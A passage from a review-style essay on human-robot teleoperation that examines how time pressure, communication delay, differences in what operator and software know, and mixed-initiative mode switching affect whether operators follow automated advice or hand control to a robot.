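| Advice shown first | 77% and 74% | 76 and 41 | 41% and 59% |
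| Own answer first | 79% and 76% | 79 and 55 | 36% and 44% |

"Poor advice followed" is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people matched. It rose significantly with the timers among people who saw the advice first. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that time pressure increases over-reliance, but the measure also counts matches where people would have chosen the same medicine anyway. People without advice also chose much worse under pressure, so some of the extra matches may have been mistakes that people would have made without the advice.

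Relying on the advice also saved time. With the timers running, people who saw the advice first earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared with 0.83 for those who answered before seeing it. The extra speed is worth the risk of mistakes when there are many small decisions and each mistake loses only one puzzle, but not when a single mistake can trap the robot.

In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They followed 51% of the poor advice without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not significant. This may be because people who had worked with timers kept similar habits in the next block without them. If robot operators do the same, a crew may keep making hurried decisions after an emergency has ended.

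People who followed more poor advice in the first half of a session tended to follow more in the second half too. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how much poor advice they followed. The group that followed less generally did better than both the AI and people without advice, while the other group did not. The pattern largely held when the researchers grouped people by the first half and scored them on the second. This check matters because people who follow less poor advice score higher almost by definition.

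On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who relied heavily on the AI scored about 55% when they saw its answer first and 70% when they had to give their own answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the AI's answer first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that making every operator answer first would slow some of them down without improving their answers.

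The researchers also report that heavier reliance was associated with faster answers, but the correlations are only −0.04 and −0.02. Correlations that small would not be statistically significant in a sample of this size, despite the very low p-values printed beside them.

Time pressure can make people follow advice less if it cuts the time they have to reconsider after seeing the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for studying a problem separately from the time for making a final decision after the advice. The effect of study time depended on the task, but people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. Someone who has already chosen an answer keeps it if there isn't time to take in a different one and accept that it is better.

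Counting accepted recommendations can also miss part of how time pressure changes people's reliance on automation. In *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 40 software developers had either one hour or four hours for a programming task and could use any AI tools they liked. AI saved the hurried developers an estimated 45% of the steps they would otherwise have taken, compared with 31% for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of AI-written code they kept. A hurried robot operator might likewise hand over more of the driving without accepting a larger share of recommendations.

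### What carries over to robots

No experiment seems to have varied both the deadline and the quality of advice while people drove a robot by hand. The closest is a simulation reported in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Liu, Ghatas and colleagues, 2017), in which the drone flew itself. In it, 24 students checked targets that software had marked in the drone's pictures. The software was right either 40% or 80% of the time, and the students had either 5 or 10 seconds to accept, correct or reject its selection. They also had to deal with intruding aircraft, warning lights and suggested changes of route.

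The students identified targets more accurately with the shorter time limit. With the better software, they scored 85.5% at 5 seconds and 77.8% at 10. The limit made little difference with the poorer software. Liu and colleagues suggest that 10 seconds was long enough for attention to wander. But the students took only 2.4 to 2.8 seconds per picture on average, so even the 5-second limit probably put little pressure on most decisions. The researchers say the software may not have recorded missed deadlines as wrong answers, which would inflate the scores at 5 seconds. They report no acceptance rates, so the experiment can't show whether the students followed more advice.

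*The Effect of Time Pressure on Human-Robot Interaction Performance during Excavator Teleoperation* (2023) compared several levels of time pressure on people operating an excavator remotely, apparently without an adviser. Excessive pressure increased cognitive load and reduced performance, while reasonable pressure reduced cognitive load and improved performance. So a deadline does not always damage an operator's own judgement, and a mild one may give them no reason to accept more advice.

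The experiments on faces, tissue and luggage also leave out much of what a robot operator does under pressure. People matching faces get all the evidence at once, but an operator often has to turn the camera or drive closer to get it. These actions use up some of the time left for deciding, and competing tasks use up more.

The operator also has some control over the deadline. A robot travelling at 1.6 metres a second reaches a fallen cabinet eight metres away in 5 seconds. If the operator slows it to 0.4 metres a second, it takes 20 seconds. Slowing down may be the best response to doubtful advice, but an experiment with a fixed time limit cannot show whether people would do it. Operators may also be unable to slow down for long. For the crew that had 20 minutes to search a network of tunnels at the World Trade Center, each delay would have left more ground unsearched.

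Failing to respond in time can also count as accepting advice in one system and rejecting it in another, whatever the operator thought of the advice. In the drone simulation, the software accepted its own selection if the student did nothing. In the luggage experiment, failing to answer counted as saying that there was no threat. When someone is steering by hand, doing nothing about a recommendation usually means staying on course, which amounts to rejecting it.

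Whether the operator should accept advice can change as the robot moves. Suppose the operator's judgement of the passage beside the cabinet is 60% accurate from eight metres away and 80% accurate from three, while the adviser stays at 80%. If their errors are independent, advice the operator disagrees with is right 73% of the time at eight metres but only half the time at three. Waiting gives the operator a better view and more reason to trust their own judgement, but by then the robot may have passed the stairwell that the adviser recommended.

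## How do communication delay and missing information affect the judgement of advice?

When communication is delayed, the robot has moved on from the place a recommendation was about by the time the operator responds. Delay also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the advice, the steering or the delay itself caused a mistake. Missing information can be a reason to accept or reject advice, depending on whether the operator or the automated system lacks it. Researchers have measured how delay affects driving, but there is hardly any direct evidence on how it changes people's response to advice.

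### An old picture and a late command

Suppose an operator controls a robot over a link with a round-trip delay of one second, and the robot is moving at 0.4 metres a second. Its software recommends turning into a doorway beside it. The recommendation takes half a second to reach the operator, who takes three seconds to decide, and the command takes another half second to reach the robot. By then the robot is 1.6 metres past the doorway, and an operator who accepts the advice without allowing for that movement will steer it into a wall.

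Advice about something further ahead stays useful for longer:

time left to decide = distance / speed − round-trip delay

If a robot is moving at 0.4 metres per second with a one-second communication delay, and the software warns of a hole 2 metres ahead, the operator has 2 / 0.4 − 1 = 4 seconds to order a stop, ignoring braking distance. Halving the speed gives the operator 9 seconds, more than twice as long, because the delay is one second at either speed.

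Delay also makes the robot harder to steer. The operator presses a key, sees nothing happen and keeps pressing, so the robot goes too far. *Enhanced Teleoperation Interfaces for Multi-Second Latency Conditions* (Luz, Silva and Ventura, 2023) describes how operators overshoot in this way and then need several corrections. Many people respond by driving more slowly, or by giving a short command and waiting to see its effect before giving the next. This "move-and-wait" strategy takes time, but it makes advice easier to judge because the robot does not move past the doorway while the operator is deciding. It works less well if people, vehicles or rubble are moving around the robot.

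A less obvious problem is that delay separates a command from its effect. Without delay, operators soon learn how far a key press moves the robot and how soft ground changes that. In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) argue that delay slows this learning and leaves operators unsure when a command will take effect, what movement it will produce and how the ground will alter that movement. This uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether a recommended manoeuvre is feasible.

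### How much delay does it take?

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where delay begins to matter. Ten people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a set route, and their commands reached the robot after 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 milliseconds. The researchers measured the robot's average speed and its distance from the ideal path, and recorded the participants' brain activity with a 32-electrode electroencephalography (EEG) cap.

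Speed and accuracy first fell significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. People slowed down as the delay grew, which should have helped them stay on course, but they still strayed further from it. Their brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Theta and beta waves grew stronger at the front of the head and alpha waves grew weaker towards the back, a pattern that earlier research links to a heavier mental workload. An operator with a 200-millisecond delay might therefore drive normally but have less attention to spare for advice, although nobody in this experiment received any.

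The EEG measures did not differ significantly between delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the drivers had reached the limit of their mental resources, and suggest 400 milliseconds as a maximum allowable delay. The study tested ten people, which is too few to support this. For alpha waves, the margin of error for the change between 400 and 500 milliseconds includes a change as large as the one between 100 and 200, so the workload may have kept rising. The 200-to-300 threshold is also uncertain, because a gradual decline could have become large enough to detect at that step. The Oxford experiments on choosing between two robots used shorter delays, and people had to judge the delays themselves rather than judge advice despite a delay.

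### Driving with a delay of 2.56 seconds

Cardinaels and colleagues tested a much longer delay. They had 24 beginners drive a simulated robot across a lunar landscape with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum for a signal between the Earth and the Moon. Each person had up to five minutes to reach a target, and did this four times with different displays.

One display showed only the delayed video. The "network" display added a timeline on which each key press moved towards the moment its effect would appear. The "path" display drew the route the robot would take if it carried out the commands perfectly. The "envelope" display drew a cone around that route to show how far slipping wheels and rough ground could push the robot off it.

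| Display | Average time | Failed to finish | Median number of long pauses | Mental demand (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed video only | 199 seconds | 2 of 24 | 5 | 13.2 |
| Network | 204 seconds | 4 of 24 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| Path | 138 seconds | 0 of 24 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Envelope | 185 seconds | 2 of 24 | 1 | 9.3 |

The researchers classed pauses of at least 2.56 seconds as long and took them as a sign of moving and waiting. Only the path display made people significantly faster. The envelope reduced mental demand, and one participant said it showed whether the robot would hit a rock, but people found it hard to steer by. The network display showed when a command would take effect, but people had to work out where the robot would be by then.

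Fewer pauses explain only part of the time people saved with the path display. The researchers estimated that each pause was associated with about 4 more seconds of driving. On average, people paused about four fewer times with the path than with plain video, which accounts for roughly 16 of the 60 seconds they saved. They probably also made fewer wrong turns and corrections.

Seeing the robot's predicted position could also help an operator judge advice, because it shows whether the robot will still be short of the doorway when the next command arrives. But the prediction can be wrong. Luz and colleagues tested a predictive display with a 3-second delay in a simulation where the wheels often lost their grip. The display made people's routes significantly longer, a sign that they overshot more, and its predictions confused them when the wheels were slipping. Prediction may have helped in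 the Hasselt simulation because the ground there pushed the robot off course only moderately, but the displays also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this was the reason.

### What delay does to experts' trust

Beginners in a simulator may have little reason to distrust the robot, since nothing happens to them if it crashes. Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, interviewed 13 experts who operate robot arms remotely. Four used the arms in nuclear plants, three underwater and three for bomb disposal. The other three were surgeons. They define trust as willingness to rely on a system because one is confident it will behave as expected.

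The nuclear operators and surgeons all said they needed almost immediate control. Some said they would refuse to use a delayed system because they would not be confident of what it would do. Bomb disposal operators accepted about a second of delay when they had to work without a cable. One of them said that if you were pulling open a car door with a robot arm and had a delay of one or two seconds, you might not notice your grip slipping until you had lost it.

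The underwater operators were more tolerant of delay. One crew had worked with a delay of about 2 seconds because of a fault, and after some practice they could still replace components and join connectors. This suggests that people can learn to trust a delayed system, but mistakes also do less harm on an empty seabed than in a patient or a reactor. The nuclear operators had little experience of delay, so their comments were partly guesses about how they would react.

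Eleven of the 13 said operators must have a thorough engineering understanding of their system, including its limits. For a robot controlled over a communication delay, that would include knowing when a strange movement is only an old command arriving late.

One underwater operator had also worked with delayed instructions from experts on shore, who watched by video and told the crew where to go. The delay varied between 7 and 15 seconds, and the vehicle often overshot its objectives until the crew slowed down. In a trial with a 24-hour delay, success depended on how clearly the experts worded their instructions and how well the crew understood the purpose of the mission.

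The interviewers did not ask whether delay changed how often operators followed recommendations. Delay could lead operators to follow them more often, if they distrust the delayed picture and rely more on an adviser with sensors on the robot, or less often, if they distrust the whole system.

### Learning whether an adviser is reliable

A one-second link delay barely hinders an operator from learning from a collision, because the picture arrives almost at once. The more serious problem is that outcomes often become clear only much later or never, as with the remains that search teams missed at the World Trade Center.

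People can learn a lot about an adviser when they find out quickly whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's confidence, judged whether its answer was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. Their judgements improved with practice, even when the displayed confidence was misleading. Without feedback, learning may stall. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to how reliable an assistant's advice was. A second experiment suggests that they needed to be told the right answers to do so.

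Two earlier studies found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without being told the right answers. One way is to notice how often an adviser agrees with you, but this works badly if your own judgements are often wrong. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent of the operator's. An operator who is right 90% of the time will agree with the better adviser in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and with the worse one in 58%. If dust and delay reduce the operator's accuracy to 60%, the figures become 56% and 52%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 4, and the operator would need about 18 times as many decisions to detect it equally reliably. Poor information therefore increases operators' need for good advice while making it harder for them to tell which adviser is better.

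### Blaming the wrong adviser

Even an operator who sees the outcome may draw the wrong lesson from it. If the operator in the first example follows the advice and the robot hits the wall, they may conclude that the adviser is bad at finding doorways, although the advice was right when the software gave it. They may instead blame their own steering and trust the adviser just as much next time, but the remedy is to decide sooner or stop first.

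Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, examined a similar problem using a naval strategy game rather than robot teleoperation. "Delayed feedback" meant that players received their final score only after a series of decisions.

Each player used five aircraft to defend one ship and attack another in games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. Players had 30 seconds to decide. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. Each of the 26 played six games, and half of them saw how confident the advisers were. The order of difficulty also varied between players, and the advisers were well trained in the medium and hard games but poorly trained in the easy ones. The analysis combines all these groups, so it can't show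 whether seeing the advisers' confidence helped people blame the right one.

The players who scored best tended to send their defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending them at once and in larger groups, which worked less well. The timing of the attack mattered less. But after a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late, and so moved away from the less harmful advice. Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant when the researchers included milder results.

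Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. But they inferred this from what players did, and have not yet analysed the questionnaires in which players said which advice they thought was wrong. A player who attacks later after a loss may just be keeping aircraft in reserve. They also do not mention adjusting their counts of changes for how many games began with each strategy, and players have more chances to abandon a more common strategy.

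The experiment also cannot show that delayed feedback caused the problem, because it had no comparison group with immediate feedback and a running score was on the screen throughout. The results fit the idea that people who are unsure what went wrong will change whatever is easiest to change. A robot operator taking advice on both route and speed could easily do the same after getting stuck.

### When operator and adviser have different information

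An operator and an adviser may have different information because of delay or, even on a perfect link, because of a limited view. A wide view can also mislead. Nuclear operators told Louca and colleagues that they could lose track of which way was down after rotating a camera. If they then braced the wrong way when switching the arm's force feedback back on, the arm could fall, and they had less than a second to catch it. Eight of the 13 experts wanted several camera views, some of them fixed.

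The robot may detect things that no camera shows. Feng and colleagues give the example of vibrations in the chassis that reveal when the wheels are starting to slip. They also point out that an operator may miss information that is on the screen, such as a hazard in plain view on the video while the operator is studying the map. The operator may then wrongly assume that they and the robot have considered the same evidence.

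An operator has reason to accept advice when the adviser has evidence about the disputed point that the operator lacks, and reason to reject it when the reverse is true. In the damaged corridor, with the operator's confidence at 70% and the adviser's at 80%, the advice was 63% likely to be right. Suppose the operator realises that the camera can't show holes in this light, so their own judgement is no better than chance. Their odds fall from 2.33 to 1, the adviser's odds remain 4, and the advice is 80% likely to be right. Suppose instead that the operator has seen water dripping on that spot and knows that the scanner is right only half the time on wet floors. The adviser's odds then fall to 1, and the advice is only 30% likely to be right (1 / 2.33 = 0.43 to 1).

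The screen looks the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart the operator has to know which sensors the advice came from and what those sensors tend to miss. New information about something else, such as a battery reading, is no reason to trust advice about the floor. The operator also should not reject advice because of a pipe they remember from the building plan if the software has already used that plan.

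The age of information matters only if the situation can change. The adviser has newer data than the operator, which is a good reason to accept its warning about shifting rubble or slipping wheels but matters little for advice about where the stairwell is. Advice that the path is clear also becomes less reliable while the operator thinks about it, because something may have moved into the robot's way.

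People may not adjust properly for differences between what they know and what an algorithm knows. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people average their own estimate with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't. According to the summary of that work in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), people relied too much on the algorithm when their own knowledge was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

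An operator might judge two gaps to be 50 centimetres wide, receive automated estimates of 70 for both, and settle on 60 each time. At the first gap, the operator is guessing from a blurred picture and the automated estimate is right. At the second, the operator has seen a cable hanging into the gap that the laser missed, and only 50 centimetres are free. A robot 55 centimetres wide will get through the first gap but jam in the second. The operator should have used the automated estimate for the first gap and their own for the second.

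*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes classroom teachers who reinterpreted an AI's recommendations, or set them aside, after considering what else they knew about the situation. In an online experiment reported in the same paper, reminding people of information the AI lacked changed how they combined that information with the AI's predictions, but did not necessarily make their own predictions more accurate. Similarly, an operator who knows that the robot's laser can't detect cables will know to look for one, but not how much to change their estimate if the picture is too blurred to show whether one is there.

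## When do operators drive by hand, and when do they hand over to the robot?

When a robot can drive itself, the operator must repeatedly decide whether to drive by hand or let the software drive. Operators tend to hand over when they trust the software more than their own driving, but many have a favourite mode, and some keep manual control even while it is failing. In experiments, operators who could switch modes did better than those who could only drive by hand. Letting the software switch modes too has had mixed results, because the operator and the software can take the controls from each other.

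Unlike a recommended turn, a handover lasts until someone reverses it, and each switch takes time. Suppose an operator drives along a corridor at 0.25 metres a second and the software would drive at 0.4. Each metre takes 4 seconds by hand and 2.5 under software control, a saving of 1.5 seconds. If the operator loses 3 seconds handing over and 3 more taking back control, the robot has to drive itself more than 4 metres before the handover saves any time.

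When the operator has another task, such as marking a survivor's position on a map, handing over may be worthwhile even if the software drives more slowly, because the robot can keep moving in the meantime.

### Trust and self-confidence

According to Lee and Moray's classic 1994 account, people use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control. The account came from four experiments that Lee (1992) described in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. While running a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants chose how much to use three automatic controllers and rated their trust and self-confidence.

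Suppose an operator rates their trust in the robot at 6 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 8. They keep manual control. If a few mistakes lower their self-confidence to 5, they hand over because their trust is now higher than their self-confidence. People also have biases, so one person may hand over as soon as the two ratings are equal, while another waits until trust is much higher.

A statistical model that followed trust and self-confidence over time, with a bias for each person, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. Part of that fit comes from the biases, which are lasting differences between people. Lee found that they matched people's general attitudes towards automation. Trust also responded to faults gradually, over several trials, so an operator might still be driving by hand some time after an engineer has fixed the software.

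Comparing trust with self-confidence is similar to using the maximum-confidence rule, except that the operator supplies both figures. If either is wrong, the operator may choose the wrong mode. Lee and Moray (1992) reported an example in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*. Operators switched to manual control when faults disabled automatic control, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure.

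One possible reason is that difficulty doesn't always reduce self-confidence. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* reports three newer experiments. In a warehouse task, people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of automation. When the task was detecting hostile ships, automation use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the last experiment, use also depended on how much workload people felt they had. If this explanation is right, a robot operator who does not notice that dust or delay has made their driving worse would have no reason to hand over.

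Operators who hand over to software they distrust may not free much of their attention. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

### What makes operators switch

People driving robots also switch modes partly by judgement and partly out of habit. Chiou and colleagues used an earlier experiment, in which only the operator could change modes, to identify three influences on switching: the operator's preferred mode, the context and falling performance. Someone who likes to be in control may return to manual driving for no particular reason. Someone who sees a cluttered doorway ahead may take over before the robot reaches it. Others wait until the robot has slowed down or got stuck.

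The researchers built software that could also switch, using falling performance as its main signal. A route planner runs alongside the robot with an idealised map, free of sensor noise and unexpected obstacles, and continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software compares this with the robot's actual speed:

error = ideal speed − actual speed

A brief pause should not trigger a switch, so the software keeps a running average:

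*E*ₜ = 0.06 *e*ₜ + 0.94 *E*ₜ₋₁

Here *e*ₜ is the latest error and *E*ₜ is the smoothed error. Each update gives the latest error a weight of 6% and the previous smoothed error a weight of 94%.

Because the robot's acceleration is limited, the planner never sets a speed more than 0.1 metres a second above the current one, so the error cannot exceed 0.1. If a robot that was on schedule stops, the smoothed error rises to 0.006 after one reading, 0.046 after ten and 0.071 after twenty. The researchers set the threshold for a "large" error at about 0.07. When the error reaches that threshold, the software switches between manual and autonomous driving. It does not switch while the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving may be backing out of trouble.

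This measure has two weaknesses. An operator driving steadily at 0.2 metres a second along a clear corridor could produce the same error as one who has stopped, because in both cases the planner's target speed is 0.1 metres a second higher. The software also treats a change of driver as an improvement without checking whether the other driver would do better.

Chiou and colleagues chose the 6% weight and the 0.07 threshold by replaying recordings of operators and finding the values that best reproduced the timing of their switches. They penalized any predicted switch that was more than 5 seconds from a real one. The software therefore imitates the operators' timing, which may not be the timing that would have helped most.

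### Mixed control in a simulator

The first test used a simulated robot in a maze-like arena of 11 by 13.5 metres. Participants had to take the robot to the far end and back as quickly as possible without collisions. In one area, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made autonomous driving worse. In another, they gave participants ten cards, each with two drawings of three-dimensional objects, and asked whether the objects were the same. Participants had to prioritise the cards over driving, so this was a good time to let the robot drive itself.

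Sixteen people drove a robot under mixed-initiative control, in which either they or the software could switch between manual driving and autonomy, and under a version in which only the software could switch. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the same people's earlier runs under human-initiative control, in which only the person could switch.

| | Only the operator switches | Both can switch | Only the software switches |
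|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 seconds | 374.2 seconds | 392.3 seconds |
| Collisions per run | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for ten cards | 40.0 seconds | 34.5 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| NASA-TLX workload | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of mode | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

With mixed control, people finished 44 seconds sooner and reported less workload than when only they could switch. Both differences were statistically significant, but the runs in which only people could switch took place seven months earlier, so everyone had already driven the same route and done the same kind of card task before trying the new software. The researchers point out that practice at switching cannot explain the improvement when only the software could switch. Practice at driving and at the card task could still explain some of it.

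The comparison between the two newer conditions is fairer, because the researchers varied their order. People finished 18 seconds sooner when both they and the software could switch modes than when only the software could, but their workload was slightly higher (p = 0.05). Letting operators help choose the mode seems to have saved time but added some effort.

The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches under mixed control, so if it helped, it may have been mostly as a safety net. One participant said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful". The software also announced each switch with a spoken message, a notice on the screen and an alarm that sounded like an aircraft engine failure. So operators could concentrate on the cards and expect a warning if the software changed the mode.

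Many of the operators' own switches may have been unnecessary. When the software alone made the switches, it made about three per run, and operators still finished faster than in their earlier human-initiative runs. Operators who switched more also did not perform better. People who switched often under human-initiative control also switched often under mixed control (correlation 0.85), which fits the idea that switching is partly a personal habit.

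### A real robot and the conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues then ran an experiment with a real robot on one floor of a university building, and this time varied the order of all the conditions. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After leaving each area, operators had to draw the route and their finds on a paper floor plan.

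Shiny surfaces in the building interfered with the laser scanner, and a weak wireless signal in one office delayed both the video and the commands. The researchers also narrowed the entrance to an office with a box that was not on the robot's map.

| | Teleoperation only | Only the operator switches | Both can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 seconds | 327.9 seconds | 349.5 seconds |
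| Collisions per run | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time spent drawing | 60.3 seconds | 54.0 seconds | 54.8 seconds |
| Drawing errors | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of mode | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human-initiative control was significantly faster than teleoperation, by 38 seconds, and operators found it less demanding. Mixed control did not differ significantly in speed from either. Its advantage over human-initiative control in the simulator did not reappear, and human-initiative control now had the better averages. Twelve people are too few to establish that human-initiative control is better, but this experiment is the fairer comparison because it does not have the seven-month gap.

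Chiou and colleagues blame conflict over control, in which the operator and the software repeatedly reverse each other's switches. Suppose an operator drives towards a hazard sign to read the lettering. The planner's only goal is the middle of the room, so the error grows and the software switches to autonomous driving. The operator presses the button to take back control and continues towards the sign. The software resets its running average and waits a couple of seconds, but the robot is still off the expected route, so the error builds up again.

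The same thing happened when operators tried to squeeze past the box. In both cases the software measured the speed correctly but misinterpreted it. A robot may be stationary because its operator is busy drawing and it needs help, or because the operator is looking at something. The exception for reversing covers only one of the many good reasons for slow progress.

The switching figures fit this explanation. Under mixed control, the software made 3.4 switches per run and the operators made 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only operators could switch. Most of those 2.6 extra switches could be operators reversing the software's switches. The software also switched more often in slower runs. Conflicts may have slowed people down, or people who were already slow may simply have triggered more switches.

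Participants said they generally trusted the software because some of its mode changes made sense, but they also found it intrusive. Some thought it was unnecessary because changing modes with a button was easy. Chiou and colleagues suggest that software that can change modes could still be useful if the link failed or the operator was incapacitated, but neither experiment tested this.

### Attempts to reduce the conflict

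One remedy is to make the software recognise what the operator is trying to do, as Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) did when they extended the original switcher in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*. Their software gives each possible destination a probability, based on its distance along the route and the direction the robot is facing. If the operator seems to be exploring a place of interest, the software leaves them in control even when the robot is making little progress towards its final goal. A higher-priority rule lets the software take over if a webcam shows the operator looking away while the robot is moving.

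Thirteen people explored a simulated disaster site with the old and new switchers. The experimenters counted an average of 9.9 conflicts per run with the old switcher and 4.8 with the new one, or roughly one every 29 and 57 seconds. The participants' own counts were slightly lower and fell by a similar amount. Collisions dropped from 1.23 to 0.23 per run. The printed p-value is 0.23, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to 0.023, so the p-value is probably missing a zero and the drop was probably significant.

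Neither finishing time nor overall workload changed significantly, but the fall in collisions still matters because a rescue robot that hits a wall may not be able to finish at all. Panagopoulos and colleagues say that collisions were frequent when the software kept taking over from operators who were trying to steer through a tight space. It is much safer to let either the operator or the software finish a manoeuvre than to switch control halfway through.

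Another remedy is to switch modes before trouble starts. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, divided the robot's route into sections and listed the hazards in each, such as uneven ground or laser noise. They used earlier simulations to estimate the robot's "health", a score for how well it was functioning, under manual and autonomous control with each hazard. In an invented example, if a section with laser noise had an expected score of 3.2 under autonomous control and 3.6 under manual control, the software would switch to manual as the robot entered it.

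Fourteen people used this predictive switcher and the original one in a simulator. They counted 3.9 conflicts per run with the original and 1.7 with the predictive switcher, while the experimenters counted 6.4 and 2.2. Nine people preferred the predictive switcher, one preferred the original and four had no preference. But the researchers had matched each section with its hazards by hand, which gave the predictive switcher information that neither the operator nor the original switcher had. A robot entering an unfamiliar building would have to detect the hazards itself.

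The predictive switcher also left people driving by hand for longer, 45% of the run compared with 36% with the original. On a second task, again comparing drawings of objects, participants took 10.4 seconds per answer with the predictive switcher and 7.9 with the original. Total driving time, the robot's health and reported workload did not differ significantly. Some of the reduction in conflict may therefore have been a trade-off against the operator's other work.

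Fewer conflicts do not necessarily mean better decisions about who should drive. The one participant who preferred the original switcher said it made silly mistakes, which were easy to notice and correct, while the predictive one might make "smarter mistakes" that were harder to detect. An operator who seldom disagrees with the software may miss a plausible error.

Neither Panagopoulos and colleagues nor Ramesh and colleagues compared their switchers with human-initiative control, where the conflict cannot arise because only the operator can switch. Their results show that mixed control can cause less trouble than the first version did, but not whether a robot crew would do better with it than with human-initiative control.

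### Taking over too soon

If only the operator can decide when to take over, the quality of that decision depends largely on whether they recognise when the robot needs help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels on its own. The robot met difficulties such as narrow passages, a steep slope and a dead end. Participants could step in once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to go to.

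Everyone watched the same recorded robot until they stepped in, which stopped the simulation. The researchers later ran it forward from that point to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored. They classed 11 people as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced, based on their experience with robotics and this simulator.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually when the robot stopped, came close to an obstacle or returned to an area it had already covered. More experienced operators gave it time to recover. One of them said after a run that the system looked as if it would have corrected itself if they had been more patient. The robot explored a larger area with help from intermediate and experienced operators than on its own, but not a significantly larger one with help from novices.

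In one tunnel, the robot explored more on its own than with human help. Its main mistake came near the end, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short one it had not. Few people noticed and corrected this. Each person could step in only once, so anyone who had done so earlier could not correct the mistake, and the experiment may therefore exaggerate the harm of acting too soon. With a real robot, an operator who interrupts unnecessarily can usually let it continue and step in again later.

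The novices had poor results but rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced people and 4.2 for the intermediate group, although 8 of the 27 did not give a rating. If control always went to whichever was more confident, the operator or the software, these novices would overrule the software more often than the intermediate group would, and with worse results.

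The differences between groups are less certain than the published p-values suggest. The analysis treats 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, and all the results for experienced operators come from five people. The pattern is still plausible, because it takes experience to tell a stuck robot from one that is planning a new route.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. This preference seemed strongest among novices, but the difference between the groups was not significant. A request could keep a novice from interrupting a robot that is about to recover, but only if the robot can detect its own difficulty. The robot might not have asked for help in the tunnel where it turned back into a passage it had already explored.

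### When the robot refuses to take over

Handing over can also fail because the software rejects it. In *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn studied 11 people who supervised a simulated vehicle on a humanitarian mission while looking for scattered supply drops. The vehicle ran into 12 difficulties, such as blocked roads and rough ground, which made it stop or drive erratically. The operator had to take over, get past the difficulty and then hand back control. If the operator tried to hand back control too soon, for instance before fully clearing an obstacle, the vehicle rejected the handover.

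Participants did not know that the "robot" was a person hidden at another driving station, whom the researchers had trained to behave like an autonomous vehicle.

Most refusals came between 5 and 20 minutes into runs that lasted about 40 minutes. After a refusal, people kept manual control for longer and tried to work out what the robot could handle. One participant tried several times to hand over near sharp bends and then gave up, saying "I kept driving until it was a straight road". People who had many early refusals were still guessing at the robot's abilities late in the mission.

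The refusals may all have been correct, since the operator had misjudged the situation each time. But the message didn't include a reason, so people drew their own conclusions, and some probably kept driving by hand on roads the robot could have managed. Most participants wanted the display to show the reason. An operator who saw "Obstacle still within two metres", for example, would know to drive a little further, whereas an unexplained refusal could mean that the robot can't handle this kind of road.

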